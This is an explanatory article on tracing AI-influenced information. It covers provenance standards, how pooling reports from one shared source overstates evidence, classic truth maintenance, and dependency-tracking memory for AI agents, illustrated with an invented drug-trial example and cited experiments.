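# Tracing AI-influenced information: records of dependence, marks of synthetic origin and the monitoring of reuse

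## What does it mean to trace AI-influenced information?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that people read, cite, edit and store. Other AI systems also use this text to produce new answers. AI-influenced information includes any statement whose content or wording an AI system shaped, even if a person edited it afterwards. Tracing it means identifying the sources that shaped it and the places where people and machines have reused it.

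Provenance is the history of a piece of information: what it came from, who or what made it, and by which steps. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), a note from the consortium that sets technical standards for the web, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which can be used to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Language models complicate provenance because a fact can get into their answers by two different routes.

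### Training and retrieval

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Those numbers hold whatever the model has learned about drugs or airlines, but no record of the page it came from. A product can also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a private collection at the time of answering and gives the model the passages it finds. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes training and retrieval as separate pipelines and points out that what a model learned from is not necessarily what it looks up.

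The difference is clearest for recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the same models with web search on and off, using five-option news questions about the US and Canada. The models answered 89–97% of questions correctly with search and 51–61% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. So if a journal corrects a study after a model's training has ended, the model's answers can reflect the correction only if a search or a user supplies it.

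The route an answer takes varies a good deal from product to product. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The operator's standing instructions also matter. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634.

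Even when a model searches the web, one paragraph of its answer can mix material from cited pages, uncited pages and training. Amani and colleagues also split answers into single claims and compared each claim with the pages that the search had returned. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched pages that the search had found but the answer never cited. Upwards of 15–20% matched no page at all and probably came from training. Material learned in training cannot be traced to a document in this way.

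AI outputs then become sources that AI systems cite. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, has been AI-written from the start. Klonick and DiResta reported in late August 2026 that it had apparently not updated any articles since April 24. They cite an independent analysis which found that AI systems had cited Grokipedia roughly 356,000 times, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Across a wider range of sites, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, classed about 16% of the sources that four AI search tools cited as AI-generated.

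### An invented example: the drug trial

In an invented example, a clinical trial finds that a drug works in adults under 50. Someone asks an AI assistant to summarize the trial report, and the summary leaves out the age limit, saying only that "the drug works in adults." A clinic copies the summary onto its page for patients, and a health journalist copies it into an article, both without opening the trial report. A 63-year-old patient then asks a second assistant about the drug. The assistant retrieves the clinic page and the article and answers that the drug works, adding that two sources agree. Months later, the investigators find a mistake in their analysis and correct the trial report.

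The lost age limit is the most realistic part of the story. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. It checked whether the summaries broadened conclusions by turning a statement about a measured group into one about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. "The drug works in adults" is an example of the first two changes. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert-written summaries of the same articles.

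Asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralize more overall. On medical abstracts, DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralizing rose from 26% to 67% when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models stayed closest to the originals. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, but *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a similar problem in research agents, which often combined separate findings for different outcomes and population groups into one broad conclusion.

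Real medical answers have also left out age. In January 2026 Google withdrew its AI summaries for certain searches about normal liver-test results. Gizmodo relayed The Guardian's finding that the summaries listed numbers without accounting for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), Google removed them only for the specific phrases the investigation had flagged.

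This copying also happens in everyday work inside companies. The essay *When AI summaries become your sources* imagines a team that approves software for internal accounts only, once certain tests pass. A summary shortens this to "the team approved the new importer," and a launch note based on the summary then says the customer rollout was approved. An assistant that retrieves the launch note can correctly cite it as the place where it found the statement, even though the team never approved the customer rollout.

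### The example as a graph

Provenance is easiest to handle as a graph, which is a set of items with arrows showing the relations between them. In the drawing below, each downward arrow runs from a source to something a person or system made from it.

```
Trial report  -- corrected later -->  Corrected trial report
(under 50)
     |
     v
AI summary
(age limit dropped)
     |
     +----------------+
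     |                |
     v                v
Clinic page        Article
     |                |
     +-------+--------+
             |
             v
Second assistant's answer
("two sources agree")
```

Following the arrows up from an item gives its ancestry, and following them down gives its descendants. The trial report is the evidence root, the original observation from which the rest descends. The clinic page and the article both feed into the second assistant's answer, but both lead back through one summary to the same trial, so treating them as two pieces of evidence would count that trial twice.

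The corrected report is a separate item because tracing has to distinguish between versions. W3C's *Prov primer* distinguishes three entities: a document as stored on a disk, its second version, and the document as it evolves over time. Here the clinic page descends from the uncorrected version, and nothing descends from the corrected one.

Papers differ in the direction of their dependence links. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, stores its links from prerequisite to dependent, as the drawing does. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write theirs from the dependent item to whatever it depends on.

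A plain arrow also doesn't show what kind of relation it stands for. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, separates nine kinds, and three of them matter for the drug trial. The summary *derives* from the trial report because it transforms the report's content. A reader can check whether the report *supports* the summary by comparing the two texts, and for anyone aged 50 or over it does not. The second assistant's answer *depends on* the article if removing the article and running the assistant again would change the answer. With the clinic page still there, it might well not change.

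### Three questions about one answer

Suppose the 63-year-old's doctor sees the second assistant's answer and wants to trace it. The doctor might ask what the conclusion was based on, which means following the arrows backwards. The doctor might also ask whether the answer was machine-made, which concerns how a single item was produced, or where the claim has gone since, which means following the arrows forwards to whoever else has read, copied or stored it.

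Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the second assistant keeps a perfect log of what it retrieved, the log lists a clinic page and an article. A reader of the log could not tell that an AI system wrote the sentence that appears in both, because the clinic and the journalist published under their own names.

Suppose the first assistant marks its summary as machine-made, using either a hidden statistical pattern in the wording (a watermark) or a signed record attached to the file (signed metadata). Anyone who detects the mark learns that a machine produced the text, but nothing about the trial behind it or the missing age limit. A search engine that found every page with the summary's wording would show how far the summary had spread, but it would miss the trial report, which is worded differently.

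Looking backwards and looking forwards use the same arrows, so they would be one task for someone who had the whole graph. In practice they are separate tasks, because each party has only a fragment. The second assistant's operator has a retrieval log, and someone at the clinic may remember where the text came from, but the investigators know about neither when they publish their correction.

The drug may still work in a 63-year-old, and a later trial could show that it does. The clinic page would then be correct by luck, because its claim would still come from a summary that left out the age limit. A summary that kept the limit would be just as machine-made.

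People who build tracing systems usually acknowledge this limit. C2PA (2025), the coalition behind the main standard for signed metadata, states that its records include no judgment about whether the provenance data in them is true. *GenProve* (2026), which trains models to attach sources to each sentence, warns that an answer can have correct provenance and still omit the evidence against it.

One hoax shows that a falsehood can spread even when its path is fully traceable. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and preprints (papers posted without peer review). As she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the methods section admitted that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the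 Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still suggested bixonimania to users after more common complaints had been ruled out. Then a peer-reviewed paper cited the preprint and described the condition as emerging, after which the chatbots treated it as more real. Smithsonian Magazine inferred that the scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. Because the falsehood began with a person, even a flawless detector of machine-made text would not have protected against it.

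Problems can also arise when every record was originally accurate. In the memory study by Wang and colleagues, a simulated assistant checks a software library, finds that it passes, and stores the result. Twenty-two chat sessions later, the user mentions a notice that a signing key has been revoked. The library depended on that key, but the notice names only the key. An assistant with an ordinary memory of separate facts still published 62% of the items that had a failure somewhere in what they depended on, each time relying on a record that was accurate when written. The clinic page similarly depends on the corrected trial, but it was already wrong about age.

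### Degrees of AI influence

Whether a text is machine-made is usually a matter of degree. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a study of how students write professional messages, found them using AI in five roles: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator. These range from corrector, where the system checks a student's spelling, to deliberator, where it works out what to write and writes it, and the student reviews the result. The students also checked that text produced in this last way did not look like AI's work, which makes the degree of influence hard to judge from the finished text.

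*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) argues that one scale cannot capture AI's role in producing a text. It proposes separate scales for how much the text was altered, how it was produced and who checked it.

| Level | Changes to an existing text | How the text came into being | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A person wrote it | None |
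| 1 | Spelling and punctuation | AI completed phrases | Automated tools only |
| 2 | Grammar | AI, from a simple prompt | A person checked parts |
| 3 | Local style | AI, from a detailed prompt | A person checked all of it |
| 4 | Restructuring of the whole | AI, over a long conversation | Several stages or independent checks |
| 5 | (no such level) | AI, through a multi-step pipeline | (no such level) |

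Three further scales record why the writer used AI, who was in control, and whether anyone could reconstruct the process. Xexéo rates the proposal itself at level 4 for both restructuring and generation, with full human review. Xexéo also warns that a traceable process can still produce poor text.

The scales measure how much an AI system was involved, which is a poor guide to how much damage it did. Deleting "under 50" removes only two words, but it changes which patients the claim covers. An assistant could also draft the entire clinic page and leave the claim intact. An AI system can also influence a statement's content even when none of its wording remains. If a nurse at the clinic had rewritten the summary from scratch, the assistant's phrasing would be gone, but the missing age limit would still have come from the assistant. A statement therefore counts as AI-influenced when an AI system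 shaped either its content or its wording.

### What to call the record

"Dependency memory" can describe a lasting record of the sources and earlier conclusions that a conclusion rests on. It is not a standard term in any field. The closest published terms are "dependency-tethered memory," from *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, and "dependency-aware state revision," from *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. Much of the older work uses the terms provenance, lineage, attribution, truth maintenance or dependency tracking.

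The words differ partly because people in different fields use the same object for different purposes. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, a retrieved passage is "evidence" to researchers who study attribution, "context" to those who build retrieval systems, and a "taint source" to those who work on security. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a scheme in which "provenance" can also mean different things: which model wrote a text, how that model is built, what it trained on, or which outside documents it used. Only the last two concern the sources of a claim, so a paper with "provenance" in its title may not address where the clinic's sentence came from.

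## When do several reports count as more than one piece of evidence?

In the invented drug trial, the second assistant told a 63-year-old patient that two sources agreed. Agreement is often good evidence. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains why, using the example of several witnesses who all say Smith committed a crime. If they were lying, they would be unlikely to all name the same man, so their agreement makes it more likely that they are telling the truth. This argument works only if the witnesses arrived at the name separately. If they had all heard it from one neighbor, they would agree whether or not the neighbor was right.

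The clinic page and the article are like two witnesses who talked to the same neighbor. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described an extreme version, in which a man doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells this and adds an intermediate case, in which two newspapers rely on the same wire report. They give the man more evidence than two copies of one paper, but less than two newspapers that did their own reporting.

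In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) works out how much evidence several reports carry together. The question is more pressing now that an AI system can turn one document into dozens of differently worded reports at almost no cost, then pool them as if they were separate findings.

### A report that adds nothing

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already held, however much it looks like extra support. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports already held and Z the new report. Then Z is an epistemic Sybil when

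```
I(Θ; Z | R) = 0
```

The left side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning Z reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already has R. If it is zero, the new report should not change that person's belief about Θ.

How much a report adds depends on what the reader already has. The article's sentence about the drug is informative to someone who has seen nothing else, but not to someone who has just read the same sentence on the clinic page. Wording and intent make no difference. The journalist who copied the AI summary meant no harm, and a careful paraphrase would have added just as little.

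### Two reports that agree

Take a yes-or-no question where both answers start out equally likely, and two reports that are each right with probability 0.7. Both say yes. If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the probability of yes is 0.70. If the two are independent, they are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so their agreement justifies more confidence:

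```
copy:         0.7
independent:  0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845
```

A rule that works only from the content of the reports gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, even though the correct answers differ. The safest compromise is halfway between them, at about 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in either case. Bara proves that no such rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if it is also given the accuracy of each report. Disagreement would show that the second report is not an exact copy, but agreement is compatible with both cases.

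The gap widens quickly with more reports. Ten copies still justify 0.70, while ten independent reports that all say yes justify more than 0.999.

The main theoretical argument for recording dependence is that there is no general method for working out from two texts alone whether they amount to one piece of evidence or two. The second assistant had the text of the clinic page and the article. However capable it was, it also needed information from outside those texts, such as a record showing that both came from one summary.

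### Many readings of one source

Reports from one source can count as more than one piece of evidence. For example, two people who read the same long trial report can each catch something that the other missed. Bara's shared-root model covers this case.

Suppose the unknown fact is a number, such as a company's revenue. A document (the evidence root) gives that number with some error, and the variance of this error, meaning its average squared size, is s. Then m readers each report what the document says, and each makes a separate reading error with variance v. Now average the m reports. The document's error is in every report, so averaging leaves it untouched. The reading errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to v/m. The average therefore has an error variance of s + v/m. Precision, written J, is one divided by the variance:

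```
J = 1 / (s + v/m) = m / (v + m s)
```

The reports are all equally reliable and equally related to each other, so a plain average is the best way to combine them, and J measures all the information they jointly give about the number.

If the readers copy the document perfectly, v is zero and J stays at 1/s no matter how many readers there are. If they make errors, extra readings raise J, but never above 1/s, the precision of a single perfect reading. If every report instead has its own evidence root, all the errors are separate, so J equals m/(s + v) and keeps growing with the number of reports.

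Naive pooling means using this last formula regardless of where the reports came from. When s and v are both 1, the two calculations differ as follows.

| Reports from one root | Actual precision | Precision under naive pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 8 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 16 |

The 32 reports carry about as much information as two reports with separate roots. Pooling them as if they were all independent gives a margin of error about four times too small. When Bara simulated this case, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time contained it only 38% of the time.

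If ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from a common source, then m reports are worth m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones. Survey statisticians have long used this correction for respondents who resemble each other. Yes-or-no reports need a slightly different calculation, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) carried out in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* for reports that are each right 65% of the time. They found that three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if it is complete.

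A more general result, which needs no assumptions about variances, is that reports descended only from one document cannot together contain more information about the fact than the document does, whatever people or machines do with it. Bara calls this the no-minting principle. An orchestrating system that sends one trial report to 32 agents may get a better reading of the report, but it gains no information about patients whom the trial left out.

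### An experiment with a language model

Bara tested the model with more than 20,000 calls to a language model of the Haiku class, the smallest in Anthropic's Claude line. Each call asked it to read a short memo about a fictional company and estimate the quarter's total revenue, which the memo didn't state. The memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier quarter, so the language model had to do some arithmetic and sometimes got it wrong. The memo's figures also deviated from the company's true revenue, and this deviation served as the root's error.

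The companies were fictional so that the model could not know the answers from training. As a check, Bara asked the model for estimates from company names alone. These estimates had a correlation of 0.165 with the true values, below the limit of 0.20 set beforehand.

Bara estimated the two variances from 100 companies and used 300 others as the test. For the test companies, Bara pooled the reports both naively and with the shared-root formula, then measured how often each method's 95% interval contained the true revenue. With a single report, both intervals contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports from one memo, the naive interval contained it only 26.3% of the time. The shared-root interval's rate stayed between 85% and 94% throughout.

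A second test kept the number of reports at 16 and changed the number of memos behind them. With one memo, coverage was 40.0% for naive pooling and 86.0% for the formula. With 16 memos, one for each report, naive pooling matched the formula at 92.7%. The low coverage of naive pooling therefore comes from reports sharing a memo, not from the number of reports.

The formula's coverage still fell below 95% because the model's reading errors were correlated. If the errors had been independent each time the model read a memo, averaging 32 readings would have cut the error variance from about 7,600 to 2,700. It fell only from about 9,200 to 7,500. The model tended to misread the same memo in the same way, with an estimated correlation of 0.72 between its errors. Adding this correlation to the formula brought coverage back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test the correction only after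 seeing the simpler formula fail, but estimated the correlation from the 100 companies outside the test.

When the correlation is this high, asking again adds very little evidence. By Bara's estimates, no number of readings of one memo would provide more evidence than about 1.23 reports with separate memos and separate errors.

These results come from one small model and one type of synthetic memo, so the exact figures will not carry over to other models or to medical papers. The formula already implied that naive pooling would become overconfident, so the experiment is more useful for showing how strongly one model's repeated readings can resemble each other, which has to be measured.

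Correlated errors also weaken the usual argument for letting many AI agents vote. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely right than wrong and the voters err independently. As Bara recounts, Dietrich and List showed in 2004 that this guarantee can fail when all the voters rely on the same evidence. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adds that agents often share training, prompts and messages, and can converge on the same wrong answer by similar reasoning.

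### Can software spot the copies?

Comparing the reports, grouping similar ones and counting each group once takes less work than keeping records. Bara tested a version that compares the explanations given with the reports' estimates. Each of 200 fictional companies had four reports, which came either from one memo or from four. A program then replaced each explanation with stock text to make the four look either alike or different, without changing the estimates.

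Changing the wording from alike to different raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Increasing the number of memos from one to four raised it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. Making the similarity standard stricter or looser did not help, because at every setting the software either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs that had separate memos or split at least 84.6% of the pairs that shared one.

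This test was deliberately hard because the stock text made wording a misleading guide to ancestry. It does not show how often such software would be wrong about ordinary reports. The clinic and the journalist both copied the summary's sentence, so a simple text comparison would have flagged them. If the journalist had rewritten the sentence, the comparison might have missed the connection. Similar wording is a reasonable clue to a shared source when there is no record, but two honest laboratories can also independently describe the same result in nearly the same words.

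### Earlier work on sensors and people

Engineers ran into a form of double counting they call data incest long before language models. In a network of sensors that exchange estimates, a sensor can receive its own estimate back as part of another sensor's estimate. If it treats this as new information, it counts its own observation twice and understates the uncertainty in its estimate.

Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, combines estimates when nobody knows how they are correlated. It avoids understating the uncertainty, whatever the correlation is, but it wastes some information when the estimates are independent. Bara points out that even partial knowledge of shared sources can reduce this waste, so an incomplete provenance record is still useful.

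People make the same mistake even when they know exactly where the information came from. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an equally reliable estimate, for instance 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best answer is their average, 7.75. One group saw the four estimates. Another group saw 12, followed by the average of 12 and each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6).

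Both groups had the same information, since participants in the second group knew how the messages were made and could undo the averages to recover the original numbers. Averaging the four messages directly gives 9.88, because the first computer's estimate then carries five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (the rational answer) to 1 (ignoring the overlap completely). The median was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the group that saw the original numbers. Higher pay barely changed these scores. Most people scored close to 0 or 1.

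The arithmetic was not the main obstacle. In a simpler version with only two messages, the median fell to zero. Most participants also answered rationally once they had worked with both the original numbers and the averages, which drew their attention to the overlap. These participants had a full description of the sources and many still double counted, so a provenance record that lists a shared source somewhere may not be enough.

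*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the same error in someone who consults an AI system. If a doctor and an AI system have both relied on the same trial, the doctor counts the trial twice by treating the system's answer as a separate opinion.

### Do language models use information about sources?

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Several paraphrases of one document changed 70–77% of the answers, while distinct documents changed 63–68%. However, when an answer changed, it took slightly more paraphrases than distinct documents to change it.

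A study of real drug trials comes closer to the patient's situation. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial and then either a later paper on the same trial or a report of a separate one. They covered three drug topics, including erenumab for migraine. When asked directly which of the two papers was independent, GPT-5.5 was right in all ten calls for each topic. But when asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it marked the later paper on the same trial as independent corroboration in all five calls for each topic. It recognized exact repeats in 45 calls out of 45.

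GPT-5.5 did considerably better when it was given trial identifiers and told to group papers by trial. On two further topics, the error fell from four calls in five to none, and the model still gave credit to separate trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, kept making the error in every call. Krishna and colleagues had only five topics that tested shared trials on their own, so the error's overall frequency remains unknown. The pattern resembles that of Enke and Zimmermann's participants, in that the model could identify the shared source but did not use that information when it weighed the evidence.

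Newer models do better when the prompt states the dependence in numbers. Shao and colleagues told several models how reliable each report was and how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right weight to agreeing reports. An instruction to count each source only once made their answers worse when the reports erred independently. The same instruction helped the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when reports from one source were fully dependent, because that model had been giving them too much weight.

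Counting each source once is therefore a crude fix, and a capable model can do better if it knows the degree of dependence. Real documents rarely come with that number. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models only a description of which reports relayed earlier ones, along with each source's past accuracy. When the models had been specially trained, eight relayed reports shifted their answers about 90% less than after ordinary training, and the models still responded to new observations. This result shows that a correct record is useful, but Huang and colleagues supplied the history of every report and did not show how to obtain it.

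Errors in counting evidence matter more when a system stores its conclusions and reuses them. In a synthetic test in *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026), about 60% of the claims that entered an agent's memory because of repetition were false, and counting distinct sources instead did no better.

### What a provenance record cannot show

Two reports with separate evidence roots can still share an error. Bara's examples include two datasets that sample the same population and two sensors exposed to the same environmental noise. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) similarly notes that databases can contain the same mistakes without any copying if they extract facts by similar methods. In the drug example, a second trial could also find that the drug works because both trials measured patients' improvement with the same faulty blood test. A graph of sources would show two roots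 but not the shared fault.

Separate reports can also share errors that AI models introduce when they read the sources. Shao and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that larger and more accurate language models make highly correlated errors, even when the models come from different companies. Two assistants that summarize separate trials may therefore overstate the findings of both in the same way.

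Knowing that reports share a source isn't enough to determine how much to discount them. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) shows that a common origin is compatible with any pattern of correlation. A record can establish that 32 reports came from one memo, but it took an experiment to measure the correlation of 0.72 between their reading errors. Reports corroborate each other independently if they agree, have different roots and share no errors, so establishing this requires evidence about both their origins and their errors.

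Records can also be false. If a system gives more weight to independent reports, anyone who wants to influence it has a reason to hide a shared source. How serious this problem is depends on who keeps the records. Even when every record is accurate, one person can create several original documents. One researcher was behind all the blog posts and preprints about the invented eye condition bixonimania, but anyone who didn't know that could have taken them for independent sources.

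A language model can also draw on what it learned in training, which no retrieval log lists. An assistant asked only to paraphrase the trial report might correct a figure or add a warning that it picked up from other papers. Its paraphrase would then contain information that the report does not, and it would be wrong to treat it as a mere copy. Conversely, two assistants might retrieve different documents but fill the gaps in both from the same press release, which each had seen in training. It would be wrong to treat their answers as fully independent, because part of their agreement would come from the press release even though their logs had no source in common.

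## How can a system remember what its conclusions rest on?

The second assistant in the drug example kept no record that the clinic page and the article came from one trial. If it had stored its answer, nothing in the store would have linked that answer to the trial report, so the correction months later would not have changed the stored answer. A dependency memory stores such links. Researchers built programs that do this long before language models existed, and recent memory systems for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) use much of the same design.

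### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle published the truth maintenance system in 1979. It works alongside a larger reasoning program and keeps the reasons for that program's conclusions. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified formal account. The system holds nodes, which stand for statements, and reasons, which connect them. A node is "in" if the program currently believes the statement and "out" if it doesn't. Each reason has an in-list, an out-list and a conclusion, and the conclusion holds if everything on the in-list is in and everything on the out-list is out. In the drug example, one reason might be:

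```
in-list:     the trial report finds a benefit in adults under 50
out-list:    the investigators have corrected the report
conclusion:  the drug works in adults under 50
```

The system keeps the conclusion as long as nobody has reported a correction. When someone reports one, the reason stops applying, and the system withdraws the conclusion and anything that rested on it alone.

A conclusion can have several reasons, and the system keeps it while at least one of them applies. If a separate trial had found the same benefit, the system would keep the conclusion after the correction. With the whole chain on record, the clinic page and the article would fail together because both lead back to the corrected trial, even though they may look like two separate reasons. Doyle's system also requires every belief to trace back to starting premises without going in a circle, so two web pages that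 cite each other can't support a claim after its original source has gone.

The system treats nodes only as labels, so if the larger program enters "the drug works in adults" as a consequence of "the drug works in adults under 50," the system will maintain that bad inference just as it would a good one. It doesn't register a contradiction until the larger program marks one. A companion procedure then traces the reasons backwards to find an assumption to give up.

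### Provenance in databases and on the web

Database researchers met the problem when scientists began copying data from one collection into another. *Data Provenance* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) noted that copying or transforming a database typically loses the information about where its data came from. *Why and Where*, published by the same researchers that year, distinguished between where-provenance, the place in the source database that a value came from, and why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether a result exists.

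Suppose a hospital database has a table of drugs with their doses and a table of trials with their outcomes, and a query lists the dose of every drug with at least one successful trial. Each dose comes from the drug table, which is its where-provenance. If a drug is on the list only because of one row in the trial table, its why-provenance includes that row. Deleting the row removes the drug from the list, even though its dose hasn't changed. A note that the dose came from the drug table would be accurate but would leave out this dependence on the trial.

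A database can compute both kinds of provenance from the query, because the query specifies exactly how the rows are combined. A language model writes a summary without any such specification, so a system has to record the summary's dependencies when it is generated or try to reconstruct them later.

W3C's PROV standards, from 2013, give different systems a common vocabulary for these records. In the drug example, the trial report and the AI summary are entities, and summarizing is an activity that used the report and generated the summary. The assistant is an agent, which in PROV means someone or something responsible for an activity. PROV describes a history but contains no rules for acting on it, so a clinic could keep a complete PROV record of its page and still leave the page online after the correction. The rule for withdrawing conclusions has to come from something like truth maintenance.

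In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues point out that a false item in memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A log of everything that went into an answer can therefore include items that don't support it. Determining whether the listed sources influenced the answer is a further problem.

### Should anyone keep all their reasons?

In *Change in View*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1986) treats reasoning as the revision of beliefs and asks what a person with a limited mind should keep. He thought that people should not keep track of their reasons for what they believe. According to a review by Feldman (1989), Harman objects that people generally can't remember their original justifications and shouldn't try, because it would clutter their minds with information they don't need. If they had to drop every belief whose justification they had lost, they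 would give up most of what they believe. Harman proposes instead that people keep a belief unless they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad.

Another philosopher, Peter Gärdenfors, argued that tracking the sources of beliefs takes too much effort, given how rarely people have to withdraw a justification. Doyle quotes this argument in order to answer it.

Doyle replied that a machine need not reason as people do, and that people might prefer one that reasons differently if it helped them do better. A program that records reasons also doesn't have to consult them every time. Gärdenfors had not estimated the work involved, and Doyle argued that the alternative, a ranking of beliefs by how firmly to hold them, would probably take at least as much work to keep up to date if it captured the same information.

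*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* describes Tether, a memory system for AI agents that uses about 80 bytes to record each dependency. The dependencies take up 11% of its store, and the language model that writes the memory processes 21% more text. With figures this low, saving storage is a weak reason for a machine not to record dependencies. Avoiding clutter is a stronger one, because a language model also has a limited amount of text in front of it at any time and can reason badly about what is there.

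Harman's own rule also needs some record of reasons. Doyle showed how to express it within truth maintenance, by giving each belief a standing reason that applies until someone directly challenges it. This works well when challenges are direct. In some experiments, people keep a belief after learning that its original evidence was invalid. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that this is irrational even by Harman's standard, because the debriefing positively undermines their reasons. But in these experiments the researcher tells participants which evidence to discard. A patient who remembers only that the drug works, and then reads that a certain trial contained an error, cannot connect the two.

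Feldman takes a position between the two sides, arguing that people often gain a new justification for a belief after losing the old one. He no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right and that nobody had corrected this one. A belief that next Sunday will be sunny, held without a forecast or any such track record, is unjustified. This suggests that a system can safely forget how it learned a stable fact. A safety verdict that depends on a signing key, or a medical claim that depends on one trial, is more like the belief about Sunday's weather, so the system should keep a record of what it rests on.

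### Why a memory of true records can mislead

The software library from the study by Wang and colleagues shows the difficulty in detail. The library, grouse version 2, uses a model called aspen version 3, which carries the signature of a key called onyx version 4. An object passes verification only under this condition:

```
object passes = its own check stands AND everything it rests on passes
```

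The agent's memory correctly recorded that all three objects passed in the first session. The later notice names only onyx, like a journal's retraction notice that names only the retracted paper. Six sessions after the notice, the user asks the agent to publish grouse.

An agent's memory can grow too large to read before every task, so software retrieves a few records that match the request. A request about grouse brings up "grouse v2 passed verification," but nothing in the request would lead the software to retrieve records about onyx. If it retrieves the same records whether or not onyx has failed, the agent will make the same decision in both cases. That decision will be wrong in one of them, because the agent should publish the library if onyx hasn't failed and hold it back if it has. The agent can tell the cases apart only by running a new check, which the memory was meant to make unnecessary.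 Bara's argument about two agreeing reports is similar, because identical texts there also called for different conclusions.

A more capable agent would face the same problem, because the missing information isn't in what it reads. Wang and colleagues looked at cases in which the memory supplied an outdated pass and the agent decided without checking. The agent published 645 of 657 items when the retrieved records contained nothing about the failed object, and still published 199 of 318 when they contained something about it. So it often failed to reconstruct the chain even when the records included part of it.

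Many memory systems replace an old record when a new one contradicts it. That doesn't help here, because "onyx v4 is no longer valid" and "grouse v2 passed verification" are about different objects and don't contradict each other.

### How Tether works

When the agent reaches a verdict, Tether records what the verdict depends on, because those facts are usually in view at that point. When something fails later, the verdicts that depended on it are usually out of view, so Tether uses the record to find them.

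1. After each session, a language model called the writer reads the transcript and a small set of stored records. It saves each fact and each verdict separately, and a verdict is either passed, failed or unsettled. The writer may record a pass only if the verification tool returned one.
2. With each verdict, the writer lists the exact versions it rests on. The record for grouse v2 lists aspen v3, and the record for aspen v3 lists onyx v4.
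3. When the user mentions the failure, the writer marks onyx v4 as failed. It does nothing about grouse, which is out of view.
4. When the user asks to publish grouse, an ordinary program follows the links from grouse to aspen to onyx through the whole store. This takes about 0.07 milliseconds and no call to a language model.
5. Because the program finds a failure along the way, it gives the agent the grouse record marked "unsettled." The agent checks the library, learns that it no longer passes, and holds it back.

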